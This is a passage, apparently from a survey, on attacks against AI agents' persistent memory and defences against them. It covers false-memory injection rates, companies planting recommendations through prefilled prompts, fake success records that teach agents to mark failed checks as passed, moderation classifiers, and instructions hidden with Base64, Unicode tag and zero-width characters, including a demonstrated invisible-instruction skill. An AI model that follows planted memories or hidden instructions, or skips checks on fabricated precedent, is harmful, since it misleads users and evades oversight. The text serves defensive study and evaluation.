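For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversation cases and 3.0–66.0% of tool-use cases, depending on the model. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a memory about tool use, but followed 60% of those it loaded. It showed the same pattern in the MemGhost tests.

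*Hidden in Memory* found that successful injections led to attacker-intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations, according to its abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site. The paper's results table shows that this range covers only related requests that loaded the memory. Related requests nearly always loaded it, so including the rest would change the range little. Unrelated requests loaded it only 3–18% of the time, and when they did, it changed the model's behaviour in at most 17% of cases.

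The researchers also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the test shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

Each document in this study contained a reusable passage of instructions designed to make the assistant save the memory. The best scanner located this passage with a score above 0.96. But the passage isn't saved in the stored entry, which reads like any other preference. Someone who inspects the memory later, or imports it into another assistant, can examine only the preference.

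Changing the system prompt gave uneven protection. An optimised warning against saving memories from outside content cut Kimi's rate from 95.0% to 6.2% for memories about conversation. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, the rate rose to 64.6% on Kimi but stayed at zero on Gemini.

### Companies that plant recommendations

False memories are also a problem outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that companies were trying to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts also tell the assistant to remember the company as an authority on its subject, or to recommend it first.

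Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies (the post's introduction says "over 50"). All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were already available, and their makers advertised them as a way to get cited by language models.

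These numbers count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how often an assistant saved the recommendation. It notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft searched only email, so it probably missed most buttons that people find while browsing.

The button puts the company's words in the user's input field. Even an assistant that perfectly separated user messages from web pages would treat the request as the user's, and a record of the request's origin would probably name the user as its author. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The search works because the prompts are crude, but it has to happen before or soon after the click. The entry left in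 memory may state only that a site is a good source on cryptocurrency, which many users might have told their assistant themselves.

Such an entry can also help people who did not plant it. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections and forums, and an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers post there.

### Records of successes that never happened

Agents with experience memory imitate what worked before. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploited this in a data analysis agent running on GPT-4o. A document led the agent to build a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 false ones. The false records described unsafe shortcuts, such as marking a failed quality check as passed, and presented them as validated practice.

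The researchers then sent 12 everyday requests. The agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false, although false records made up only 9.1% of the store. The experiment measured only what the agent retrieved, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have taken the shortcut. Srivastava and He wrote the records and requests by hand, and 12 requests are too few for a precise percentage.

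These records would be fairly easy to spot, because skipping a check is bad practice whether or not it once succeeded. A subtler record might describe a step that looks harmless but never took place, such as fetching settings from a certain site. To detect it, the reader would need to know whether the task ever ran.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent digitally sign each record after completing a task successfully. A record from an outside document would then lack a valid signature. They didn't test this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) objects that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the record. An attacker who takes over such a component, for example a plugin, can use it to sign false records. Better evidence comes from the system that runs the tools. Lin and colleagues explain that *Proof-of-Execution Memory* has this system write a receipt, which the agent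 consults before it skips a step as already done. A receipt can confirm that a check ran, but not that repeating an old procedure is wise.

### Asking someone who knows

The user is the obvious authority on their own preferences, so the agent can ask before saving that they prefer job offers without a liability clause. The question should quote the exact entry and name the document it came from, since anyone would be likely to say yes to "Shall I remember your contract preferences?" The agent also has to ask before the entry takes effect, because the user may not notice a missing clause until after the contract is signed.

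Asking the user to confirm a memory works less well for facts. The user knows how many playlists they have, but probably doesn't know whether a supplier has changed banks, and may simply trust the agent that asks. People who are asked too often also start approving memories without reading them. Nobody seems to have measured how many false memories users would catch this way. Pulipaka and colleagues list user review among the defences they did not systematically evaluate.

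To check a fact about an organisation, the agent or the user needs a source independent of the one that supplied it, because rereading the original page adds no evidence. The company's staff directory can confirm a help desk number, and a phone call can confirm new bank details, provided the caller takes the phone number from an old contract and not from the message that announced the change.

Several sources are better than one only if they don't depend on each other. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong number. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the number from the third, the chance is still 10%. An attacker can easily create this kind of agreement by publishing the same claim on several sites. Lin and colleagues call this manufactured corroboration. They add that an agent's own summary of a claim,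 or a trusted tool that repeats it, can also make the claim seem better supported than it is. A system that counts supporting documents therefore needs to trace where each document got the claim.

### Comparing a new entry with old ones

Checking a new entry against existing memory takes less work than checking it against an outside source. If the store already lists one official travel agency and a new entry names another, the system can hold back the new entry until someone reviews it.

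The first entry on a subject has nothing in memory to contradict, though. If a company's agent has never stored a help desk number, a false one raises no conflict. When the real number arrives later, it conflicts with the false one, and a system that favours existing entries would reject the real one.

Even without an attacker, correct updates often contradict older entries, because phone numbers, policies and preferences change. In LongMemEval, the memory benchmark that Karunanidhi used, 78 of the 500 questions cover such updates. Always keeping the newer entry would solve this problem, but it would also let an attacker replace any fact by contradicting it. Some systems already work roughly this way. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent's memory may delete older entries in favour of newer ones.

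A contradiction is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show which side is right. The system should keep both entries, with their dates and sources, and use neither for anything important until it has resolved the conflict. The dates are also useful afterwards because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a former policy may still be needed to explain an old decision even though it no longer applies to new ones.

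Some defences compare records with one another. A-MemGuard has a language model reason from each retrieved record separately and flags records whose reasoning disagrees with the rest or seems unsafe. *MAFIA* (2026) tested it on an agent that works with hospital data. In three of the nine test settings, for example, it flagged 59–76% of the poisoned records, depending on the attack, but also 40–48% of the harmless ones. Some false alarms are to be expected, because genuine records of different tasks naturally differ. The paper concludes that A-MemGuard raises too many to be the only defence in the setting tested.

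*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants only a few records, but fails when the attacker plants so many consistent ones that they become the norm and the genuine records become the outliers.

### Trusted origins for payment details and security contacts

A system can also give less weight to anything from outside. Aegis does this when it ranks memories for retrieval:

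score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the request. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content, regardless of what it contains. If the other terms are equal, an outside entry ranks above one from the user's conversations when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity.

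At the default weights (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), that threshold is 0.175. The wording of the false memories gave them a lead of 0.32, so the defence raised accuracy only from 30.0% to 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed w_s to 0.45 and w_t to 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

The stronger setting had a serious drawback. In a separate test without any attack, Karunanidhi labelled the entries containing the correct answers as outside content. The system then retrieved none of them, so accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. This is an extreme case, but a user whose useful information comes mostly from emails and web pages could lose a lot of it. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries may come from outside, but he has not yet built or tested this.

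A strict rule makes more sense if it covers only the few facts where an error would do serious harm, such as bank details, login addresses and security contacts. An agent could still store a note that an invoice announced a new account number, but it couldn't pay into that account until an authorised person or the company's supplier database had confirmed the number. According to Lin and colleagues, a system called PerMIT goes further and ties each confirmation to one exact value and one tool, so approval to show an account number in a summary would not allow the agent to send money to that account.

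Such a rule will delay some genuine updates and won't catch a wrong number entered by an honest employee, but it stops a forged invoice alone from redirecting a payment.

### Forcepoint's risk score

The security company Forcepoint has proposed combining several of these checks into one number. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* illustrates this with a company's travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruptions. Text near the bottom of the page, hidden from human visitors, names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The program that extracts the page's text includes the hidden part, and the assistant saves the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake provider.

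Faizan proposes that the system calculate a risk score before saving an entry. A request to remember something for the future adds 30 points, an unfamiliar company or web address adds 30, and a conflict with an existing entry adds 40. Sensitive subjects, such as banking details and emergency contacts, add 20. The source's reputation also counts, though the post gives no point value for it. If the score is high, the system would reject the entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user.

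The travel page would receive at least 80 points, or 120 if the memory already named another provider. Scoring only the saved claim, without the request to remember it, would lower the total by 30 points. Faizan's example entry has a score of 70, but the post doesn't explain how the points add up or what the threshold is.

The post includes sample code, which Faizan describes as a proof of concept, but the code uses different rules. It doesn't check for contradictions, and it scores entries when the agent retrieves them. An entry gets 25 points for each of five features: a word such as "official", a word such as "provider" or "booking", a web address, a word such as "emergency", and no user confirmation. The agent refuses to use an entry that scores 50 or more. The scores below follow from those rules. The first two entries come from Faizan's post, and the third is Karunanidhi's playlist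 example.

| Entry | True? | User confirmed it? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider | No | No | 100 | Agent refuses to use it |
| Official travel provider: Corporate Travel Portal | Yes | Yes | 50 | Agent refuses to use it |
| The user has 15 Spotify playlists | No | No | 25 | Agent uses it |

The sample code would therefore reject the company's real travel provider, even after the user had confirmed it, and accept the false playlist count. Different weights could fix the first error but not the second, because the score depends on an entry's subject, wording and origin, none of which shows how many playlists the user has. The score may still be useful for choosing which entries to check with a phone call.

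Faizan reports testing the score only in a simulation with the one invented web page, so gives no detection or false alarm rate. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, published on 9 August 2026, comments that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't stop an agent from treating a false entry as true once it gets through. A proper test would need true and false entries on the same subjects and in the same style, including many genuine changes of supplier, address and phone number.

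## Harmful rhetoric

Rhetoric can do harm even when it contains no code, instructions or checkable claims. Examples include a pamphlet that describes an ethnic group as a disease, a manifesto that glorifies an attack, and a letter that uses guilt to manipulate its reader. An agent with such text in its memory may repeat it to people. The text may also change what the agent itself says and favours, such as which job applicants it ranks highest.

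These two harms need different tests. A developer can look for text that the agent shouldn't repeat by examining the memory entries themselves. To find out whether an entry has influenced the agent, the developer has to examine the agent's answers, because how polite or vicious an entry sounds doesn't reliably show whether it changes them.

### Policy, score and threshold

A moderation classifier compares a text with a written policy, gives it a score for each category of harm, and flags it if a score exceeds a threshold. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe how several systems do this. Google's ShieldGemma receives the text and a policy in plain English, and calculates how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the text breaks the policy. If z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two answers, the probability of a violation is

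p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Chance and Chang counted any score above 0.5 as a violation. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation gives separate scores for hate and harassment. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 returns a verdict and a category, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns only a verdict, so a reviewer can't tell whether it flagged the text for hatred or for something else.

What counts as an error depends on the policy. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two sample policies on hate speech. Under the first, the moderator removes text only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a characteristic such as race or religion, and allows slurs used without that intent. Under the second, the moderator removes every slur regardless of intent, and removes text when in doubt. Both policies are for public posts. A memory store is private, so its developer needs separate rules for what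 the agent may keep and what it may repeat.

### How often classifiers fail

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 moderation systems on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 of them hate speech, and 300 harmless ones. The systems caught an average of 73.3% of the hate speech, the second-lowest average of the eleven harmful categories. The table shows some of the models that anyone can download and run.

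| Model | Hate speech caught | All harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 91.0% | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 83.0% | 93.1% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 83.0% | 92.5% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6% | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.2% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% |

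Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the hate speech prompts, but there were only 100 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. Its results also depend on the threshold. The table counts texts that Qwen3Guard rates "controversial" as harmful. Counting them as not harmful would lower the share of all harmful prompts caught from 94.9% to 82.3%.

Larger general-purpose models did not do better. With a short prompt that asked only whether the text was harmful, GPT-5.2 caught 64.4% of the hate speech and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62.0%. Longer instructions raised Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy by ten percentage points but lowered GPT-5.2's.

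These results cover only easy cases, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline text. WildGuard flagged about one of their 300 harmless prompts. But when Chance and Chang gave it 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs, it flagged every post in which the slur was "reclaimed", meaning that members of the targeted group were using it among themselves with pride or affection. WildGuard's developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, but most memory entries, like these posts, aren't requests to a chatbot.

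The other systems' labels also differed from the human labels. At least five people from the communities concerned had labelled each post. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and did worst on the n-word. The labellers had assumed that each post's author belonged to the community, which a classifier often can't infer from the text.

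A more detailed policy helps somewhat. When Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the system may miss more real abuse. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that models that read both text and images flag less harmless content when the policy gives detailed rules with reasons.

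Reclaimed slurs are only part of the problem with dialect. Chance and Chang did not test dialect without slurs, but they cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity.

For other languages, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested the best available classifier for each language on tweets. In every language, removing whatever the classifier flagged would either delete a lot of harmless text or leave a substantial share of the hate speech online. The classifiers were better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful, which can help a reviewer decide what to read first. The study used the commercial Perspective API and openly available models trained to detect hate speech, so current language models may do better.

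Manipulative text is harder to test for because it may contain nothing offensive. BELLS-O has a category for harmful manipulation, but the example Waibl and colleagues publish is a request for manipulation tactics, not a text that manipulates its reader. Asking a model whether a text would persuade people is also unreliable. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply would change the view expressed in an online post, and they agreed only slightly with human labels.

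### Quotation and endorsement

Philosophers distinguish between using words to say something and mentioning them, which means talking about the words themselves. A researcher who studies extremism may want an agent to remember passages from a manifesto, and those notes would mention the manifesto's words. If the agent stored the same passages as its own outlook, it would be using them.

Classifiers often fail to distinguish using harmful rhetoric from quoting it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues found that the language models of the time flagged replies that quoted harmful claims to refute them (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024). Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

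Quotation doesn't explain every high score, though. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed block quotes and common slurs from replies that opposed hate speech, and the average toxicity score hardly changed. Most of those replies presumably scored high because of their own wording. Research notes can consist almost entirely of quotations, so mistaking quoted rhetoric for the writer's own could cause many more errors there.

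A classifier needs the whole entry, including any attribution, to distinguish a description of a document ("The manifesto calls migrants an invasion") from an expression of the view itself ("Migrants are an invasion"). It also needs the entry's location. *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists SOUL.md among the files that specify an agent's beliefs and personality. A hateful passage with an attribution may be legitimate in a folder of research notes, but it does not belong in SOUL.md, which OpenClaw loads every time it runs.

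Agents' notes sometimes state a user's claim more confidently than the user did, so an agent summarising a long session could also drop an attribution such as "the manifesto calls". Keeping the source in the same sentence as the quotation should make this less likely, and the system can check the entry again after each summary.

### How reading and debate change a model's answers

Influence on the agent is easier to study if "belief" means only what a model answers or chooses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then repeated the questions. To test actions, they had the models choose between options that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

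In the debate and persuasion tests, another model argued with the tested model about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading test, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research test, the model searched for its own material. Each cell shows the share of stated answers that changed, followed by the share of actions that changed.

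| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | n/a | n/a | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
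| Gemini 2.5 Pro | n/a | n/a | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Reading had a smaller effect than argument, but it is closer to what happens when an agent imports a document. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed far more of its stated answers than of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. A test that only measures stated opinions could therefore miss a change in an agent's actions.

The percentages count changes in either direction, which makes a text's influence look larger than it is. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated answers after reading, but it moved a net of only 7.2 points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. Some of the remaining changes may be ordinary variation from one answer to the next. For the debates, Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests on which the models had disagreed,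 and models may change their answers more easily on those.

Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question before the model read the text. Grok 4 changed its answers on 90.0% of the questions after reading the conservative texts, both in full and with 200 relevant sentences masked. For DeepSeek-V3.1, masking sometimes reduced the change and sometimes increased it. The test used only ten questions and six texts, but the results suggest that finding and cutting the offending sentences may not remove a document's influence.

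All of these models are more than a year old. Geng and colleagues also asked the second set of questions immediately, with the text still in context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist in memory.

### Agents that read one another's posts

Agents also read text by other agents, for example on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and describes a platform without human users. But *When Agents Talk* notes that people can get around the check meant to keep them from posting, and cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

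*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. Hostile posts early in a thread were followed by significantly more conflict in later replies, although agents rarely escalated a dispute and usually stopped replying. The study was observational, so part of the pattern may come from thread subjects that provoke hostility in both early posts and later replies. An agent that replies also has the thread in its context, so the hostility could spread without being stored in memory.

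According to an analysis summarised in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour on Moltbook depends mostly on its SOUL.md file and much less on how other agents react. Some agents can edit that file themselves, and in documented cases their personality has drifted or become hostile. A hateful post is therefore probably more dangerous if the agent copies the post's attitude into SOUL.md than if it only reads the post.

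### Hostility that survives a summary

No study seems to have measured whether harmful rhetoric stored in persistent memory changes what an agent says or does in later sessions. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tracks the user's beliefs, not the agent's, over 10 to 50 sessions.

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which simulated 200 pairs of online discussions among agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had the same neutral instructions in both discussions. They saw the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion.

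The Detoxify classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. All the summaries scored below the threshold, and those of the hostile discussions averaged 0.085. Yet the messages that followed those summaries averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. A summary that reports strong disagreement can contain no insults and still lead the next agent to expect hostility.

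The message an agent was answering could also be hostile, so the summary wasn't the only possible cause. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed the agents only the summary, the gap after summaries that passed the check was still 0.097. But average toxicity across all later messages rose by 0.012, compared with 0.168 when the agents saw both the summary and the message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap when agents saw both was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that a clean-looking summary can carry hostility, but not that it usually does.

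A moderation check belongs before compaction, while the original wording is still there to examine. Rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086, while redacting or rewriting hostile messages before the agent summarised them reduced it to less than 0.001.

Memories about a user's personality can change how an agent acts on unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories that described a user as, for example, impatient or keen to save money, then set tasks where these traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. Dabas and colleagues had refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this effect, so it would probably be less common in ordinary use. The study concerned personality rather than rhetoric, but a stored hateful attitude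 might also affect unrelated actions.

### Testing the agent with and without the entry

A developer can test a suspicious entry by giving the agent the same prompts with and without the entry in memory, using a fresh session each time. For an entry that expresses contempt for an ethnic group, the prompts might include opinion questions about the group, a task such as ranking job applicants, and some unrelated tasks. The developer should also check that the agent loads the entry.

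It is better to replace the entry with a neutral one of similar length on the same subject than to remove it, and to compare choices or ratings instead of wording, because any change of context can alter the wording of an answer. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a two-sentence edit to an agent's description of itself substantially changed the text of its answers, and undoing the edit didn't bring the old wording back.

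The effect of the entry is then the difference between two shares, d = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of runs in which the agent makes a certain choice with the entry and p₀ is the share with the neutral replacement. With n independent runs of each version, the standard error is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

Suppose the agent rejects a qualified applicant from the group in 50% of runs with the memory entry and 30% without it. With 20 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the difference is about −10 to +50 percentage points, so the entry may have no effect. With 200 runs of each, the interval is about 11 to 29 points, which is good evidence of an effect. Few developers could do 400 runs for every entry, but they might for a change to SOUL.md.

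The same method can identify which of several entries is responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent retrieves one memory that looks suspicious and another that looks ordinary but contains a malicious payment address. Only neutralising the ordinary-looking memory changes the agent's harmful action, though a content filter would have flagged the suspicious-looking one.

A difference in the answers shows that the entry has influence, but somebody still has to decide whether that influence is harmful, because a user's real preferences are also supposed to change what the agent does. The test also covers only the questions asked and the model that answered them. Testing entries one at a time can miss harm that builds gradually, as in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), where no single message was responsible.

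## Encoded and invisible payloads

An attacker can hide code, instructions or false claims from a reviewer by changing how the text is written or displayed, so a defender has to recover the original text before testing it. Some attackers also craft strings that make a memory system retrieve a planted entry when the attacker wants it used.

### Why a model can read what a person can't

The Unicode standard assigns every character a number, called its code point. Some characters have no visible shape, so a person reading the screen can't see them, but a language model still receives their code points.

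Encodings such as Base64 produce visible text that people can't read. Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and uses each group to select one of 64 printable characters. The word "memory" becomes "bWVtb3J5" in Base64, or "6d656d6f7279" in hexadecimal, which uses only 16 distinct characters. A search for "memory" finds neither. Many models can read short Base64 strings directly, and an agent with a command line can decode longer ones exactly. The Yahoo Finance skill used Base64 to obscure its script for macOS users, and VirusTotal decoded the script to see what it downloaded.

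The tag block is a range of invisible characters that mirrors the printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set. The letter A is U+0041, and its invisible counterpart is U+E0041. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), almost no font displays these characters, yet several leading models process them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

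A word spelled with look-alike letters appears normal to a reader but is a different string to a computer. The Cyrillic letter а (U+0430), for example, looks the same as the Latin a (U+0061) in most fonts. A filter that searches for a company's name will miss a version with one Cyrillic letter, and a stored web address containing such a letter can look exactly like the real one but lead to another site.

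Web pages can hide text through styling, such as white text on a white background. Programs that extract a page's text often ignore styling and so pick up the hidden text, as in Forcepoint's example of the fake travel provider. Comments in a page's source code don't appear on screen either. Skills have the same weakness because SKILL.md uses Markdown, a simple formatting language that allows such comments. An agent that opens the file will see comments that are hidden from someone reading the formatted version.

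A person can read a payload written as text in an image, but a text scanner can't. A model that accepts images may follow it, as in the MemHarmBench test with a product picture.

The skill scanner that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built treats instructions hidden in Base64, Unicode or another language as prompt injection, not as a separate kind of threat.

### How often models follow invisible text

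In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models 30 trivia questions, adding an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Some instructions used tag characters. Others spelled out each letter in binary, using two zero-width characters (which take up no space on the screen) as the 0 and 1. An attack counted as successful if the model gave only the hidden answer. Graves ran the test with and without a tool for running Python code.

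| Model | Followed without the tool | Followed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because the model can write a short program to decode the text. These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page, because in three of the four test conditions the system prompt included a hint that hidden text was present, and in two of those it also included decoding instructions. Without any hint, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions without the tool and 0–11% with it.

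Unlike someone who controls only a web page, the author of a skill can put a hint in the system prompt, because agents load the skill's name and description there. But the hint would have to be readable, so a reviewer could notice it.

Whether models followed the hidden instructions also depended on the type of invisible character. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tag characters, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none. But GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of those encoded in zero-width characters, so a filter that removes only tag characters would have done little to protect it. Newer models may behave differently.

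### An invisible instruction in a real skill

In February 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hidden instruction can survive a careful human review. In *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, he describes adding invisible tag characters to a security skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When he used the altered skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a phrase he had chosen and ran a command that fetched a script from the web. The agent didn't ask first because he had switched on automatic approval for commands.

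A single demonstration can't show how often the attack works, and Rehberger notes that the result depends a lot on the model. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He didn't know whether Anthropic had made this change on purpose. The claude.ai website still had no such protection for skills when he checked.

Rehberger also published a scanner that searches files for invisible characters and converts tag characters back into readable text. It flags any run of more than ten consecutive tag characters and gives a high rating to a file with more than 100 scattered ones. For most other invisible characters, including zero-width ones, it only reports that they are present.

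He ran the scanner on ClawHub and on OpenAI's skills. It found some invisible characters but no hidden instructions. Most of the characters were parts of emoji, and a few came from test files for security scanners. ClawHub was still fairly small then, so the result is weak evidence about skills published since. By October, VirusTotal was reporting on malicious skills that hide instructions from reviewers.

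### Listing unexpected characters

A scanner should read the raw file, before another program cleans or displays it, and list every code point that is unusual for that kind of text. The list should include tag characters, zero-width characters, and the controls that switch text between left-to-right and right-to-left. Graves cites earlier research that used these controls to make source code look different on screen from what the computer runs.

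Deleting everything on the list would damage legitimate text. The flag of England is an emoji made from a black flag, five tag letters that spell "gbeng", and a closing tag. Without the tags, only the black flag remains. The flags of Scotland and Wales work the same way. Each of these sequences contains six tags, which is below Rehberger's limit of ten. A stricter rule would allow tag characters only in those three sequences and would also catch very short hidden messages.

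Many other emoji use a zero-width joiner. A woman, a joiner and a microscope together display as a female scientist, and removing the joiner leaves two separate emoji. Graves points out that some Indian scripts also need this character.

Persian uses a related character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep parts of a word visually separate. In the word for "I want", می‌خواهم, it comes after the first two letters. Removing it joins the two parts and misspells the word. Graves's binary code also uses the non-joiner as one of its two characters. A scanner therefore has to use context to distinguish normal use, such as one non-joiner between Persian letters, from abnormal use, such as a long run of them between two English words.

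Some hidden messages are not attacks. *On Seeding Watermarks* proposes that teachers put invisible text in an assignment to identify students who paste the assignment into a chatbot.

### What normalisation changes

The next step is normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same character into one. Unicode Standard Annex #15 defines four forms. Two of them, NFC and NFD, handle cases such as é, which Unicode can represent as one character or as an e followed by an accent. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also replace variants such as full-width Latin letters with their ordinary equivalents.

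None of the four Unicode normalisation forms converts a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters. The forms also leave tag characters, zero-width joiners and zero-width non-joiners unchanged. A filter that normalises a text and then searches it for suspicious words can therefore miss words spelled with look-alike letters and instructions written in invisible characters.

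The annex also warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text, because they can change its meaning. For example, both turn 10² into 102, so normalising a memory entry before saving it could create a false fact. The scanner should normalise a copy and leave the original unchanged.

Unicode has other tools for characters that normalisation misses. NFKC_Casefold removes most invisible characters, including tags and joiners, and converts capitals to lower case. For look-alikes, Unicode's Technical Standard #39 defines a "skeleton", a version of the text that replaces each character with a standard one of similar shape. If a new web address has the same skeleton as the company's real address but different code points, it is probably an imitation.

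The same standard describes how to find words that mix alphabets. This check catches a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter, but not a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. *On Seeding Watermarks* also describes messages hidden in the choice of ordinary words. No character check can find these, but a model would have to know the code to read them.

### Decoding within set limits

The scanner then looks for strings that could be encoded and tries to decode them. It should check whether the result is readable text or a recognisable file, because a string can decode successfully without ever having been encoded. The word "password", for example, is valid Base64.

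Checking whether a Base64 string decodes to printable text is a strong test for all but the shortest strings. Twenty Base64 characters decode to 15 bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so the probability that 15 random bytes are all printable is (95/256)¹⁵, or about one in three million. A scanner that accepts only ASCII would miss text in most languages other than English, so it should also check for valid Unicode text.

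Decoding can produce another encoded string, so the scanner has to decode again, and an attacker can exploit this to exhaust its resources. Gzip, a common compression format, can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file could expand to about 10 gigabytes. The scanner therefore needs limits on the number of layers, output size and decoding time. It should never run what it decodes. If it reaches a limit or finds encrypted data, it should report that it couldn't finish, and the system should treat the entry as unchecked, not safe.

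For code, a sandbox can avoid this problem by letting the program decode its own payload. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop them* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, a sandbox from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. SkillDetonate labels sensitive data when a skill reads it and tracks the label through files, programs, network connections and the agent's context, even if the skill compresses the data or encodes it in Base64. If the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, the sandbox passes them to the agent in the same session to observe the later stages too.

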